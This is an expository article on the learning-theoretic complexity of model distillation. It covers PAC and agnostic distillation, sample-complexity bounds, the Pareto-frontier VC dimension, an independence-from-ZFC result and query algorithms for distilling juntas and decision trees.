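# The learning-theoretic complexity of distilling one model class into another

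## Distillation stated as a learning problem

Distillation means using a trained model, called the source model, to produce another model, usually a smaller or simpler one, that gives the same output on almost every input. People distil large models to save time and money when running them. They also distil to get a model they can understand. A neural network computes its outputs from thousands or billions of numerical weights and is close to unreadable, but a person can follow a short list of yes/no tests.

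Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, compressed ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers because these predict well together but take too much storage and time to run. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the small model on soft labels, the probabilities that the large model assigns to all possible answers. In their speech-recognition test, a single ordinary model classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, an ensemble of ten such models 61.1%, and one model distilled from the ten 60.8%. Soft labels also speed up gradient descent, the usual procedure for fitting weights. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, trace this speedup to less noise in each step, with no change in the model that training finally reaches.

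Researchers were already distilling models for readability in 1995, when Craven and Shavlik turned neural networks into decision trees (flowcharts of tests on the input) in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They evaluated the trees on four data sets by accuracy, the share of test cases the tree gets right; fidelity, the share on which the tree agrees with the network; and comprehensibility, measured by the number of tests in the tree and the number of symbols in those tests. On heart-disease records, the network was right in 84.5% of cases and the tree in 81.8%, and the two agreed in 94.1%. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across the four data sets. The theory of distillation concerns only fidelity, so a perfect copy in this sense repeats the source model's mistakes.

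### A running example

A decision tree with 11 nodes can illustrate the definitions. It assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each 100-bit input. Five nodes each test a single bit, chosen arbitrarily here, and the other six are leaves that each hold an output. The input length and tree size come from *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024), the paper that set up the theory.

- The root tests bit 3. If bit 3 is 0, the tree tests bit 17. A 0 there leads to output 0, and a 1 leads to a test of bit 42, whose value is the output.
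- If bit 3 is 1, the tree tests bit 58. A 1 there leads to output 1, and a 0 leads to a test of bit 90, whose value is the output.

No path has more than three tests, so the tree has depth 3. A function that depends on only k of its input bits is called a k-junta. This tree depends on only five of its 100 input bits, so it is a 5-junta.

Suppose someone trains a neural network on examples labelled by this tree until the network computes the same function. Boix-Adserà did this for randomly generated trees, training a five-layer network on 100,000 random inputs for each tree of depth 3. The trained network is a long list of weights, and the tree is not visible in them. Distilling the network into a decision tree means recovering the tree's 11 nodes.

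### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 the definition of learning on which most of the later theory rests. Its name, PAC learning, stands for "probably approximately correct". The definition starts from an unknown function f that belongs to a known class F, and from an unknown probability distribution D over inputs. The learning algorithm receives n inputs x1, ..., xn, sampled independently from D, together with their labels f(x1), ..., f(xn). It must output a function g from a class G, the hypothesis class. The error of g is the probability of a mistake on a fresh input from the same distribution:

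error(g) = Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], for x drawn from D.

An algorithm (ε, δ)-learns F with n samples in time t if, for every distribution D and every f in F, it finishes within time t and its output satisfies

Pr[error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the random choice of samples. The number ε is the "approximately" in the name and δ the "probably". With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs must end in a function that is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The allowance δ is necessary because an unlucky set of samples can miss an important group of inputs altogether.

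The requirement "for every distribution" is strong, since the same algorithm has to work whether the 100 bits are independent coin flips or closely correlated. But the definition measures error on D, so g may be wrong wherever D puts almost no probability.

### PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà changes one thing. The function f itself goes into the algorithm, in whatever form it has; for a neural network, that means the weights. The class F now has the name source class, and G, from which the output must come, is the target class. The source class is (ε, δ)-distillable into the target class with n samples in time t if some algorithm, for every D and every source model f in F, finishes within time t and outputs a g in G with

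Pr[error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The formula is the same as for learning. The samples no longer need labels, because anyone who holds f can compute them.

Distillation is never harder than learning. Any algorithm that learns F with hypotheses from G can also distill a source model f from F, using f to label the n samples and then training on them. Its guarantee still holds, and the only extra computation is n evaluations of f. Practitioners also use this method. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) describes using a network to label a large stock of unlabelled data and then training a tree on that data, since trees usually need more data than networks to reach the same quality.

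If F and G are the same class, the problem is trivial because the algorithm can return f without using any samples. When the classes differ, two separate difficulties arise.

One of them is that D remains unknown. A network's weights determine its output on every input, but not which inputs will turn up. This matters when the target class contains no exact copy of the source model. Suppose the target class in the running example consists of trees with at most one test. If the 100 bits are independent coin flips, the best such tree outputs bit 3. When bit 3 is 0, it errs only if bits 17 and 42 are both 1, and when bit 3 is 1, only if bits 58 and 90 are both 0, so its error is 1/4. If instead bit 3 is always 0, bit 17 is always 1 and the rest are still coin flips, the network's output equals bit 42. The tree that outputs bit 42 then has no error, and the tree that outputs bit 3 is wrong half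 the time. The network is the same in both cases, so a learner can tell which case it faces only from samples from D.

With coin-flip inputs, PAC-distillation into one-test trees is plainly impossible for any ε below 1/4. Agnostic distillation is the variant for such cases. It asks for a g that comes close to the best model in the target class, however good or bad that is:

Pr[error(g) − min error(g′) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

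where the minimum runs over all g′ in G. At ε = 0.05 an agnostic algorithm may return a one-test tree with error up to 0.30 for coin-flip inputs, but it must stay below or at 0.05 on the distribution where bit 42 decides everything. If G does contain an exact copy of f, the minimum is zero and the agnostic requirement coincides with the ordinary one. Agnostic distillation also has a precursor, the known-labelling model of Shalev Ben-David and Shai Ben-David (2011), which Boix-Adserà identifies as the special case where F contains every possible labelling.

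| | PAC learning | PAC-distillation | Agnostic distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | the distribution D and the function f | the distribution D | the distribution D |
| Known | samples from D with their labels | samples from D and the source model f | samples from D and the source model f |
| Wanted, with probability at least 1 − δ | g in G with error at most ε | g in G with error at most ε | g in G with error at most ε above the best in G |

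The other difficulty is computational, and it remains even when the target class contains an exact copy of the network. Suppose the target class is all trees of depth 3. With unlimited time, an algorithm could evaluate the network on all 2^100 inputs (about 1.3 × 10^30) and write down a matching tree without any samples, but no real computer can do this. The practical question is how fast an algorithm can rewrite a function from one form into another when nothing in the list of weights is marked as "the test of bit 58".

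*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) shows how much the source model can help by comparing distillation with learning from labelled samples. For trees of depth r on d bits, Boix-Adserà's distillation algorithm takes time polynomial in d and 2^r. Nobody knows whether such trees can be learned from labelled samples in less than d^O(r) time, where the exponent grows in proportion to the depth. At d = 100 and r = 10, 2^r is 1,024 and d^r is 10^20. However, the distillation algorithm requires the linear representation assumption, which states that weighted sums of the source network's internal values reproduce the steps of the tree.

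### Kinds of access to the source model

PAC-distillation assumes the algorithm has the whole source model. In practice, the model's owner may release only part of it, and results in the field depend heavily on which part is released.

Labelled samples are the weakest kind of access. Someone who records the inputs and outputs of a running system but cannot influence the inputs is in the same position as a PAC learner.

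Query access also lets the learner choose the inputs. In the running example, it can fix 99 bits, flip the remaining one and see whether the output changes. Random samples rarely allow this comparison, because two random inputs of 100 bits practically never differ in exactly one place. Craven and Shavlik used queries to fix a weakness in ordinary tree-growing methods. Every test in a tree divides the training data, so the tests near the bottom are chosen using very few examples. With coin-flip inputs, only about one sample in a thousand reaches a given node after ten tests. Their algorithm, TREPAN, generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to a node and has the network label them, until at least 1,000 cases are available for choosing the next test. TREPAN does not use the network's internals, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work equally well on other kinds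 of opaque model.

Some interfaces also return gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes with each input coordinate. One gradient covers all 100 inputs of the example network. Ordinary queries can approximate it, using one query at the point itself and one for each coordinate, provided that the network accepts fractional inputs and reports its output to enough decimal places. Gradients therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of roughly d, which is large for an image with a million pixels and modest for the example network.

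Weight access is the strongest kind. Someone with the weights can compute any label, query or gradient, and can also record the internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The representation map φ sends an input x to the vector of these activations, and Boix-Adserà's algorithm for trees uses φ(x) as well as the outputs. Because weight access includes the weaker kinds, an algorithm that needs only queries also works for someone with the weights, and a problem that is hard with the weights is at least as hard without them. However, no kind of access to the model reveals D, so samples of typical inputs must come from elsewhere.

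### Measures of difficulty from learning theory

How hard a learning problem is depends partly on what form the answer may take. In proper learning, the output must belong to a prescribed class, such as the trees with at most s nodes. Improper learning allows any output that predicts well. The fastest known method for learning a decision tree of size s from examples takes d^O(log s) time, but, as Boix-Adserà notes, the tree it returns may have d^Ω(log s) nodes, far more than s. (O and Ω mark upper and lower bounds up to a constant factor, here in the exponent.) Such a tree predicts well but is too large to read easily. Finding the smallest tree that fits the data is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Distillation is defined as proper, with G as the prescribed class, because an improper algorithm could just return the source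 model.

The VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how many samples learning takes. A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some function in the class produces exactly that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. It is infinite if there is no largest one, and then no finite number of samples suffices for agnostic learning. Otherwise the number of samples that agnostic learning needs is, up to constant factors,

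(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

A class must contain at least 2^m functions to shatter m inputs. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests and eight leaves, so there are at most 100^7 × 2^8 (about 2.6 × 10^16) different trees on 100 bits. This is less than 2^55, so the class of these trees has VC dimension at most 54.

When some tree fits all the labels exactly, as in the running example, a rough count of the trees shows that a few thousand examples are enough. A tree with error above 1% agrees with n random examples with probability at most 0.99^n. At n = 4,240, the sum of these probabilities over all 2.6 × 10^16 depth-3 trees is below 1%. So with probability above 99%, every depth-3 tree that fits all 4,240 examples has error at most 1%. The VC dimension doesn't account for the time it takes to find such a tree, which becomes a problem when learning deeper trees from examples.

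Lower bounds on time are much harder to prove than lower bounds on samples, so theorists often prove them only for a restricted family of algorithms. The usual choice in learning theory is the statistical-query model. An algorithm in this model queries the average, over D, of a function of an input and its label with values between −1 and 1, and receives an answer that is correct up to a fixed tolerance. It has no access to individual examples. Many standard methods fit this model or can be adapted to it, because they use data only to estimate averages.

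Parity functions show why averages can be a poor source of information. Suppose the label is 1 if an odd number of k particular bits are 1, and the task is to find those k bits. When the inputs are coin flips, any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. As a result, at a tolerance of 0.1, one answer can rule out at most 100 candidates. With 100 bits and k = 3, there are 161,700 candidates, so the algorithm needs at least about 1,600 statistical queries. With k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 candidates, and the minimum rises above 10^11 queries. Parities on k bits are k-juntas, so juntas are at least as hard. Boix-Adserà cites a 1994 result by Avrim Blum and colleagues that the complexity in this model is on the order of d^k for k-juntas and d^Ω(log s) for trees of size s.

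These bounds are evidence about learning in general, but not proof. Noise-free parities are easy to learn by solving a system of linear equations, a method the bounds do not cover because it works on individual examples. This method fails when the labels are noisy, and the conjecture that juntas take about d^k steps to learn assumes noisy data. The bounds also do not apply to algorithms that can query the source model on inputs they choose, as distillation algorithms always can.

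## How many samples distillation needs

An algorithm with unlimited computing time and access to the source model f lacks only the distribution D. The samples show which inputs are common and which are rare, and sample complexity is the number of samples needed for this. Because computing time is unlimited, this number doesn't depend on whether f is given as a network, a tree or a table of outputs.

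### Error patterns

For a source model f and a candidate g, the error pattern of g is the function

(f ⊕ g)(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 if f(x) = g(x).

The error of g is the probability that its error pattern is 1 on an input drawn from D. Boix-Adserà puts every distillation problem into one standard form by replacing f with the zero function, which always outputs 0, and every g in G with its error pattern. The zero function and the error pattern of g disagree exactly where f and g disagree, so each candidate's error stays the same under every distribution. An algorithm for either problem therefore solves the other with the same number of samples.

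Distilling the source class F into G takes as many samples as distilling whichever single f in F needs the most. A distillation algorithm is given f, so it can use a different procedure for each f, and the other members of F don't matter.

In the running example, with trees of at most one test as the target class, G contains 202 functions, two for each of the 100 bits and two constants. Each function has an error region, the set of inputs where its error pattern is 1. An algorithm can compute these regions from the network without any data. Distillation then means choosing, from the 202 known regions, one that rarely contains an input drawn from D.

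### Perfect distillation

F is perfectly distillable into G if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some algorithm (ε, δ)-distils F into G. Some pairs of classes don't meet this definition, however many samples the algorithm gets. For example, if G contains only one model and it disagrees everywhere with a model f in F, the error in distilling f is always 1.

Suppose the input space has N inputs and D is uniform, so that each input has probability 1/N. Then perfect distillation is possible only if G contains every f in F. Perfect distillation must work for ε = 1/(2N) and δ = 1/2, so for every f in F, some g in G has error at most 1/(2N). Disagreeing with f on even one input would give an error of at least 1/N, so g must agree with f on all N inputs, and f is therefore in G. An algorithm can then return f itself, which makes no errors and uses no samples.

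When the input space is finite, as it is for 100-bit inputs or digital images of a fixed size, perfect distillation is possible only if G already contains an exact copy of every source model. The difficulty then lies entirely in the computing time needed to find the copy, rather than the number of samples.

The proof relies on an extremely small ε, below 10^−30 for 100-bit inputs. At a fixed, realistic ε, samples can matter even on a small input space. Suppose there are 200 inputs, and G contains exactly one model for each input, which disagrees with f only on that input. Perfect distillation is impossible, since G has no copy of f. But some input always has probability at most 0.005, so a model with error below 0.01 always exists. Without samples, any way of choosing a model, random or not, fails on some distribution at least 49.5% of the time, because 99 of the inputs can each have probability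 just above 0.01. With enough samples, an algorithm can estimate all 200 probabilities and choose a model that errs on a rare input.

Perfect distillation is possible in more cases when the input space is infinite. Texts of unlimited length, for example, form a countable space, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For every m, applying the argument for finite spaces to the first m inputs shows that G contains a model g_m that agrees with f on all of them. Boix-Adserà's algorithm draws n samples, finds the largest of their numbers, m*, and outputs g_m*.

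This output can err only on inputs numbered above m*. Let M be the largest number such that the inputs above M have total probability greater than ε. The algorithm can fail only if all n samples are numbered M or lower, and each sample is with probability below 1 − ε. The failure probability is therefore at most

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn),

which is at most δ as soon as n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3.0 and the bound is 300 samples.

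This bound doesn't depend on F or G. For example, let F contain every function from the whole numbers to {0, 1}, and let G contain those that equal 1 at only finitely many numbers. For any f and m, some member of G equals f on the first m numbers and is 0 afterwards, so perfect distillation is possible and 300 samples are enough. No finite number of labelled samples is enough to learn F, because its VC dimension is infinite. Boix-Adserà argues that this kind of gap supports a division of labour in which a large institution trains a model on a huge amount of data and smaller ones distil it with far fewer resources. The support is partial, since the theorem doesn't bound computing time.

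The bound cannot be improved in general, as a simple pair of classes shows. Let F contain only the zero function on the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and let G contain the functions

g_i(x) = 1(x > i), for i = 1, 2, 3, ...,

where 1(x > i) equals 1 if x exceeds i and 0 otherwise. A larger i always means fewer errors, but no i is largest. Consider a distribution that puts a probability q, slightly above ε, on some distant number m and the rest on the number 1. With probability (1 − q)^n, every sample equals 1. The algorithm then has no information about m, and whatever rule it uses to choose i, one can pick m so large that i almost certainly falls short of it. In that case the output errs at m and its error is q, which is too high. So the algorithm meets its guarantee for every m only if (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 298 samples are too few and 299 are enough, one fewer than the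 formula gives. Boix-Adserà states the result up to a constant factor. The last line of the printed proof has a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, but this affects only the constant.

Perfect distillation also requires the target class G to stay the same as ε and δ shrink. Someone who distils a network into a logical circuit or a tree may well accept a larger one for higher accuracy. G then grows as ε falls, and the 300-sample bound no longer applies. Boix-Adserà leaves the sample complexity of this case open. If the size is limited in advance because a person has to read the result, G usually contains no exact copy of the network, and the natural goal is to find the best model within the limit.

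### When the target class has no exact copy

Agnostic distillation requires a model whose error is within ε of the best in G. This can take many more samples than perfect distillation. Suppose there are two inputs, a and b, and G contains two models, one that errs only on a and one that errs only on b. If D gives a probability 1/2 + ε and b probability 1/2 − ε, the models' errors differ by 2ε, so the algorithm has to determine which input is rarer. This is the same problem as determining which side of a slightly biased coin is more likely to come up. In n samples, the share of a's varies by about 1/(2√n) by chance, and this has to be well below ε. So n must be well above 1/(4ε²), which is 2,500 at ε = 0.01. Perfect distillation takes only on the order of 1/ε samples because its algorithm only needs to see a region of probability ε once.

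*Learning a Classifier When the Labeling Is Known* (Ben-David and Ben-David, 2011) studies the case where F contains every possible labelling of the inputs. It proves that if a finite number of samples suffices for a target class G, the number needed is either 0, of order 1/ε, or at least of order 1/ε².

They also showed that a simple combinatorial property of G determines which of the three cases holds. For a countable input space and deterministic algorithms, a short derivation gives such a property. Let Z be the set of inputs on which at least two members of G disagree. Inputs outside Z cannot affect which member of G is chosen, because all members do equally well there.

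- If every labelling of Z occurs in G, some g matches f on all of Z. It is the best choice under every distribution, so the algorithm needs no samples.
- If G shatters every finite subset of Z but some labelling of the whole of Z is missing, the number is of order 1/ε. The algorithm can number the inputs in Z and proceed as in perfect distillation.
- If G fails to shatter some finite subset of Z, the number is at least of order 1/ε².

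To see where 1/ε² comes from, take a smallest set S that G fails to shatter, and a labelling f of S that no model in G produces. Because G shatters every smaller set, for each input in S some model in G errs on that input and matches f on the rest. The lowest error comes from erring only on the rarest input, so the algorithm has to find that input. If two inputs are almost equally rare, it faces the coin problem again.

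The middle case cannot occur on a finite input space, because Z is then finite. For each of the 2^100 inputs of 100 bits, at least two trees of depth 3 disagree, but there are at most 2.6 × 10^16 such trees, far fewer than the number of ways to label those inputs. So agnostic distillation into these trees takes at least order 1/ε² samples for some source models. The same applies to any class of trees small enough to read. A particular source model can need far fewer samples. For example, a network that computes a depth-3 tree exactly needs none.

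In distillation, f fixes every label, so the 1/ε² comes entirely from not knowing how often each input occurs. Ben-David and Ben-David therefore also obtain a lower bound of order 1/ε² for agnostic learning when the labels are a fixed function of the input. This bound does not depend on noise, the usual explanation for 1/ε² in agnostic learning, where the same input can appear with different labels.

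Ben-David and Urner (2014) studied this setting further in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels* and found that the VC dimension d no longer determines the number of samples needed. Some classes need only about d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and others need at least order d/ε². They also describe classes that an improper learner can learn with about d/ε samples, while every proper learner needs order d/ε². Requiring the output to come from a prescribed class can therefore increase the number of samples needed as well as the computation.

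### A lower bound from pairs of inputs

The number of samples can also grow with the size of the input space. Boix-Adserà proves this with 2m inputs arranged in m pairs. The source model is the zero function, and each model in G outputs 1 on one input of every pair and 0 on the other. G contains all 2^m such models, and each differs from the source model on exactly m inputs.

In each pair, one input has probability (1 − α)/(2m) and the other has probability (1 + α)/(2m). The best model errs on the rarer input of every pair. Each pair in which a model instead errs on the more common input adds α/m to its error. The algorithm must therefore learn which input is more common in each of the m pairs, which is like finding the direction of a coin's bias. It has about n/m samples per pair and needs on the order of 1/α² to do much better than guessing. When α is a constant multiple of ε, it needs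 on the order of m/ε² samples in total.

Boix-Adserà's theorem states that at least m/(20000ε²) samples are necessary for every ε up to 1/100 and every δ up to 1/2, but the proof only covers δ below 1/70, or about 1.4%. It sets α = 70ε and shows that an algorithm with fewer samples fails with probability at least 1/70. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that uses fewer samples and has δ = 0.05.

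Setting α = 20ε closes most of the gap. The same calculation then shows that, for some distribution of this kind, a model chosen from too few samples errs on the more common input in at least 18.8% of the pairs on average. An excess error above ε requires more than 5% of the pairs to be wrong. Since the share of wrong pairs cannot exceed 100%, an average of 18.8% implies that it exceeds 5% with probability at least (0.188 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 14.5%. The bound m/(20000ε²) therefore holds at δ = 0.05. It does not extend to δ = 1/2, because with a single pair an algorithm can pick one of the two models at random and be right half the time without any samples.

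The constant is small, so at ε = 0.01 the bound is only m/2 samples. The bound matters because it shows that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even when the source model is the simplest possible function. The sample count cannot grow faster than that, because agnostic distillation into G is no harder than agnostic learning with G, and the VC dimension of G is at most the number of inputs.

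### Discarding models that are never best

The VC dimension of G always gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed, but distillation can sometimes use fewer, because an algorithm that holds f can compare the error patterns of models in G before it sees any data. If h errs only on inputs where g also errs, then h is at least as good as g under every distribution, so the algorithm can discard g. The set of models left after all such eliminations resembles the Pareto frontier in economics, the set of options that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

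In Boix-Adserà's definition, a subset H of G Pareto-dominates G with respect to f if, for every g in G, some h in H makes no errors that g does not also make. The Pareto-frontier VC dimension, written VCdimPF(F; G), is the lowest VC dimension that the error patterns of such a subset H can have, for whichever f in F makes this number largest. Agnostic distillation then needs at most

C · (VCdimPF(F; G) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

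samples, for some constant C. To achieve this, the algorithm first discards models until only H is left. It then uses f to count the errors of each remaining model on the samples and returns the model with the fewest. The guarantee for this second step is the ordinary one from agnostic learning, applied to H in place of G.

The Pareto-frontier dimension can be much smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose the input space has size N, every model in G errs on one particular input, and G contains every possible combination of errors on the others. The VC dimension of G is then N − 1. But the model that errs only on the one unavoidable input dominates all the rest, so H needs just that model and the Pareto-frontier dimension is 0. The Pareto-frontier dimension is also 0 whenever G contains f, because f makes no errors. In the example with m pairs, no model dominates another, so none can be discarded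 and both dimensions equal m.

All these examples suggest that the Pareto-frontier dimension might determine the sample complexity exactly, up to constants, as the VC dimension does for agnostic learning. Boix-Adserà shows that it does not. In the counterexample, the source model is the zero function and the inputs form three rows, each numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. G contains two kinds of models:

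- For each non-empty finite set of inputs in the top row, one model errs on that set and on one further input in the middle row. Every finite set has its own middle-row input.
- For each input in the bottom row, one model errs on that input and nowhere else.

No model's errors contain those of another, so the algorithm cannot discard anything. The models with errors in the top row can produce every combination of errors on any finite part of that row, so the Pareto-frontier dimension is infinite. (As printed, the class lets different finite sets share a middle-row input, which makes some models dominate others. Giving every set its own input removes the problem.)

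Yet distillation needs no samples. The algorithm picks one of the first 1/(εδ) inputs in the bottom row at random and returns the model that is wrong only on that input. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 2,000 inputs. Under any distribution, at most 99 of them can each have probability above 0.01, so the model's error exceeds 0.01 with probability at most 99/2,000, just under 5%. The dimension is infinite because of the top-row models, which the algorithm never uses.

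A more careful definition could handle this example, perhaps by ignoring models that the algorithm can safely leave out. But for set-theoretic reasons, no definition resembling the VC dimension can fully succeed.

### A problem the axioms of mathematics do not settle

After the reduction to the zero function, agnostic distillation means choosing, from a known family of functions with values 0 and 1, one whose average over D is nearly as low as possible. Swapping 0 and 1 turns this into a search for a function whose average is nearly as high as possible. Fan Chen and Sasha Rakhlin pointed out to Boix-Adserà that learning theorists already knew this problem as EMX, short for "expectation maximisation" or "estimating the maximum". EMX is equivalent to the General Learning Setting, Vladimir Vapnik's broad framework.

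Shai Ben-David, Pavel Hrubeš, Shay Moran and colleagues proved in 2017 that the solvability of one EMX problem is independent of ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), the standard axioms of mathematics. This means that the axioms neither prove nor refute that the problem is solvable. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) explain in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that this differs from the undecidability of problems in computer science such as the halting problem. The question here is whether any rule for turning samples into an answer exists, even one that no computer could carry out.

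In terms of distillation, the source model outputs 1 on every real number between 0 and 1, and each model in G outputs 1 on only finitely many of them. The distribution D puts all its probability on a countable set of numbers, so the error is well defined for every possible rule. For any target below 1, some finite set of numbers therefore has at least that much probability, and the algorithm has to find such a set.

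If the inputs were whole numbers, the algorithm for countable spaces would do this with 300 samples by outputting every number up to the largest sample, so one sample would determine the whole output. No such rule works for the reals. Suppose every real number had a finite set attached to it so that, of any two reals, at least one was in the other's set. Take an infinite list of reals. Their sets together contain only countably many numbers, so some real y is outside the list and all of these sets. The set attached to y would then have to contain the whole list, but that set is finite.

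Two samples can be enough to determine the output, but only if the set of real numbers is not too large. The sizes of infinite sets start at ℵ0, the size of the set of whole numbers, and continue with ℵ1, ℵ2 and so on. Under the continuum hypothesis, which is independent of ZFC, the set of reals has size ℵ1, so the reals can be put in an order, unrelated to their usual one, in which each has only countably many predecessors. Each real's predecessors can then be given their own numbering. The algorithm finds the sample r that comes last in this order, and then, among the other samples, the one with the highest number in r's numbering. It outputs r together with all predecessors of r up to that number.

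The algorithm returns a finite set that contains all the samples and is determined by two of them. If the set determined by a given pair misses more than ε of the probability, the other n − 2 samples all fall inside it with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−2). There are at most n² choices of the pair, including the case where all samples coincide, so the algorithm fails with probability at most n²(1 − ε)^(n−2). For example, 1,800 samples are enough when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

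If the set of reals has size ℵ2, three samples can determine the output in a similar way, and in general size ℵk requires k + 1 samples. But ZFC also allows the set of reals to be larger than ℵk for every finite k. In that case no fixed number of samples works, and the distillation problem has no solution. Whether 1,800 samples are enough therefore depends on which axioms are added to ZFC.

This also rules out a counterpart to the VC dimension. A VC dimension of at least m always has a finite witness, namely m inputs and the 2^m functions that shatter them. Ben-David, Hrubeš and their co-authors say that a dimension has finite character if every lower bound on it has a witness made up of finitely many inputs and functions. They found two models of ZFC (mathematical universes in which all the axioms hold) with the same inputs and the same functions. The two models have the same finite witnesses,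 so any dimension of finite character has the same value in both. Yet the problem is solvable in one model and unsolvable in the other, so no such dimension can determine whether it is solvable. By the equivalence with EMX, the same holds for agnostic distillation.

### Later independence results

The set-theoretic argument applies only to uncountable input spaces, so it does not cover 100-bit inputs or even texts of unlimited length. On a finite space, some number of samples always suffices for agnostic distillation, and the argument does not rule out a dimension that predicts this number well. Work on related learning problems has begun to show how much the size of the space matters.

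Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra list several problems in which learnability has since turned out to be independent of ZFC, including bandit learning and proper learning with more than two labels. Another is estimating the share of a population that has a positive label, the subject of *On the Complexity of Learning a Class Ratio from Unlabeled Data*. A finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for this task, and for one class of functions ZFC does not settle whether the task is possible.

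Their own paper concerns positive-only learning, in which the learner sees only samples with label 1 but its errors on all inputs count. As in distillation, the output must belong to the prescribed class. They describe a class with VC dimension 2 for which the existence of a deterministic learner is independent of ZFC. A randomized learner, however, can learn the class in every model of ZFC.

The class is built from an infinite set A and an infinite list of extra inputs, the markers b1, b2, b3, .... Each function in the class is 1 either on a single input or on all of A and one marker. Suppose the samples are many different members of A. A function that is 1 on a single input misses almost all of them, so the learner has to choose a function that covers A. Each of these also gives label 1 to a marker, and the samples don't show which marker has that label. A randomised learner picks a marker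 at random from a long list, so it is unlikely to pick one that is common in D and has label 0. The same device makes the bottom row of Boix-Adserà's counterexample harmless.

A deterministic learner has to rely on differences between samples to vary its choice of marker. Ben-David and colleagues show that this fails if A is large enough, because a theorem by Paul Erdős and Richard Rado then guarantees an infinite subset of A on which the learner responds in the same way to every sample of n distinct inputs. If it always chooses the same marker there, it fails on a distribution that gives this marker label 0 and a high probability. If it always chooses a function that is 1 on a single input, it misses most of the inputs with label 1.

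They prove this for sets larger than any obtained from the reals by taking the power set finitely many times. For input spaces smaller than ℵω, the first cardinal above every ℵk with finite k, they show that a deterministic learner exists exactly when three combinatorial conditions hold. This covers all countable spaces. The conditions are a finite VC dimension and two requirements on how the functions that fit a sample overlap. Failures of the two overlap requirements do not appear to have finite witnesses, so even on small spaces the criterion differs in kind from the VC dimension.

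## Distilling with queries alone: juntas and decision trees

When the target class contains an exact copy of the source model, the main resource distillation requires is the computing time to find that copy. A few hundred queries are enough to distill a junta that depends on a handful of bits. For decision trees, the difficulty depends on the input distribution and on how small the tree has to be.

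### Finding the bits of a junta

The search for a relevant bit starts from two inputs with different outputs. In the running example, the input with 100 zeros has output 0 and the input with 100 ones has output 1. The first query sets the first 50 bits to 1 and the rest to 0. The output is 0, because bit 3 is 1 while bits 58 and 90 are 0. Changing bits 51 to 100 from 0 to 1 must change the output, so at least one of those bits is relevant. With the first 75 bits set to 1, the output is 1, which narrows the search to bits 51 to 75. Five more queries, with the first 62, 56, 59, 57 and 58 bits set to 1, leave only bit 58. Each query roughly halves the candidates, so a search among d bits takes about log2(d) queries, which is 7 for d = 100 and 10 for d = 1,000.

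To find another relevant bit, the algorithm needs two inputs that agree on all the relevant bits it already knows but have different outputs. It can get them from a stock of random inputs. The k relevant bits have 2^k possible settings, and a random input has each setting with probability 2^−k. For k = 5, a stock of 255 random inputs contains all 32 settings with probability at least 99%, since 32 × (31/32)^255 is just below 0.01.

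The algorithm queries the source model on every input in the stock. It then repeatedly picks two inputs from the stock that agree on the known relevant bits but have different outputs, and runs a binary search between them to find a new relevant bit. As long as a relevant bit is missing, the stock contains such a pair, because some two settings of the relevant bits differ only in that bit and have different outputs. When no pair is left, the algorithm has found all the relevant bits. The stock includes all 32 settings of these bits, so the first round of queries also gives the full truth table. For d = 1,000 and k = 5, the total is at most 255 + 5 × 10 = 305 queries.

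Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, give a more economical algorithm. For δ up to 1/k, it needs on the order of

k log d + 2^k log(1/δ)

queries, and its running time is polynomial in 2^k, d and log(1/δ). The simple method above has an extra factor of k in the second term, because it waits until the stock contains every setting. Bshouty and Costa only wait for one revealing pair per relevant bit. They also begin by assigning the d bits at random to k³ groups and giving all bits in a group the same value. With probability at least 1 − 1/k, no two relevant bits share a group, so most of the search takes place among k³ groups (125 for k = 5) instead of d bits.

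No algorithm can do much better. Each answer is a single 0 or 1, so q queries can distinguish at most 2^q functions. About 3.5 × 10^22 functions depend on exactly five of 1,000 bits, so an algorithm that is right 99% of the time needs at least 75 queries. Bshouty and Costa show that, in general, any algorithm needs on the order of k log d + 2^k queries, even if it can use randomness and sometimes fail.

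Boix-Adserà applies this result to neural networks. If a network of any architecture computes a k-junta, an algorithm can distil it into an explicit list of k bits and a truth table, with ε = 0 and no samples from D.

The result assumes that the network computes a junta on every input. A trained network may behave like one only on inputs that resemble its training data. Binary search mixes two inputs, and the mixtures may not resemble inputs from D. If the network's outputs on these mixtures are irregular, the search can end at a bit that rarely affects the output in practice.

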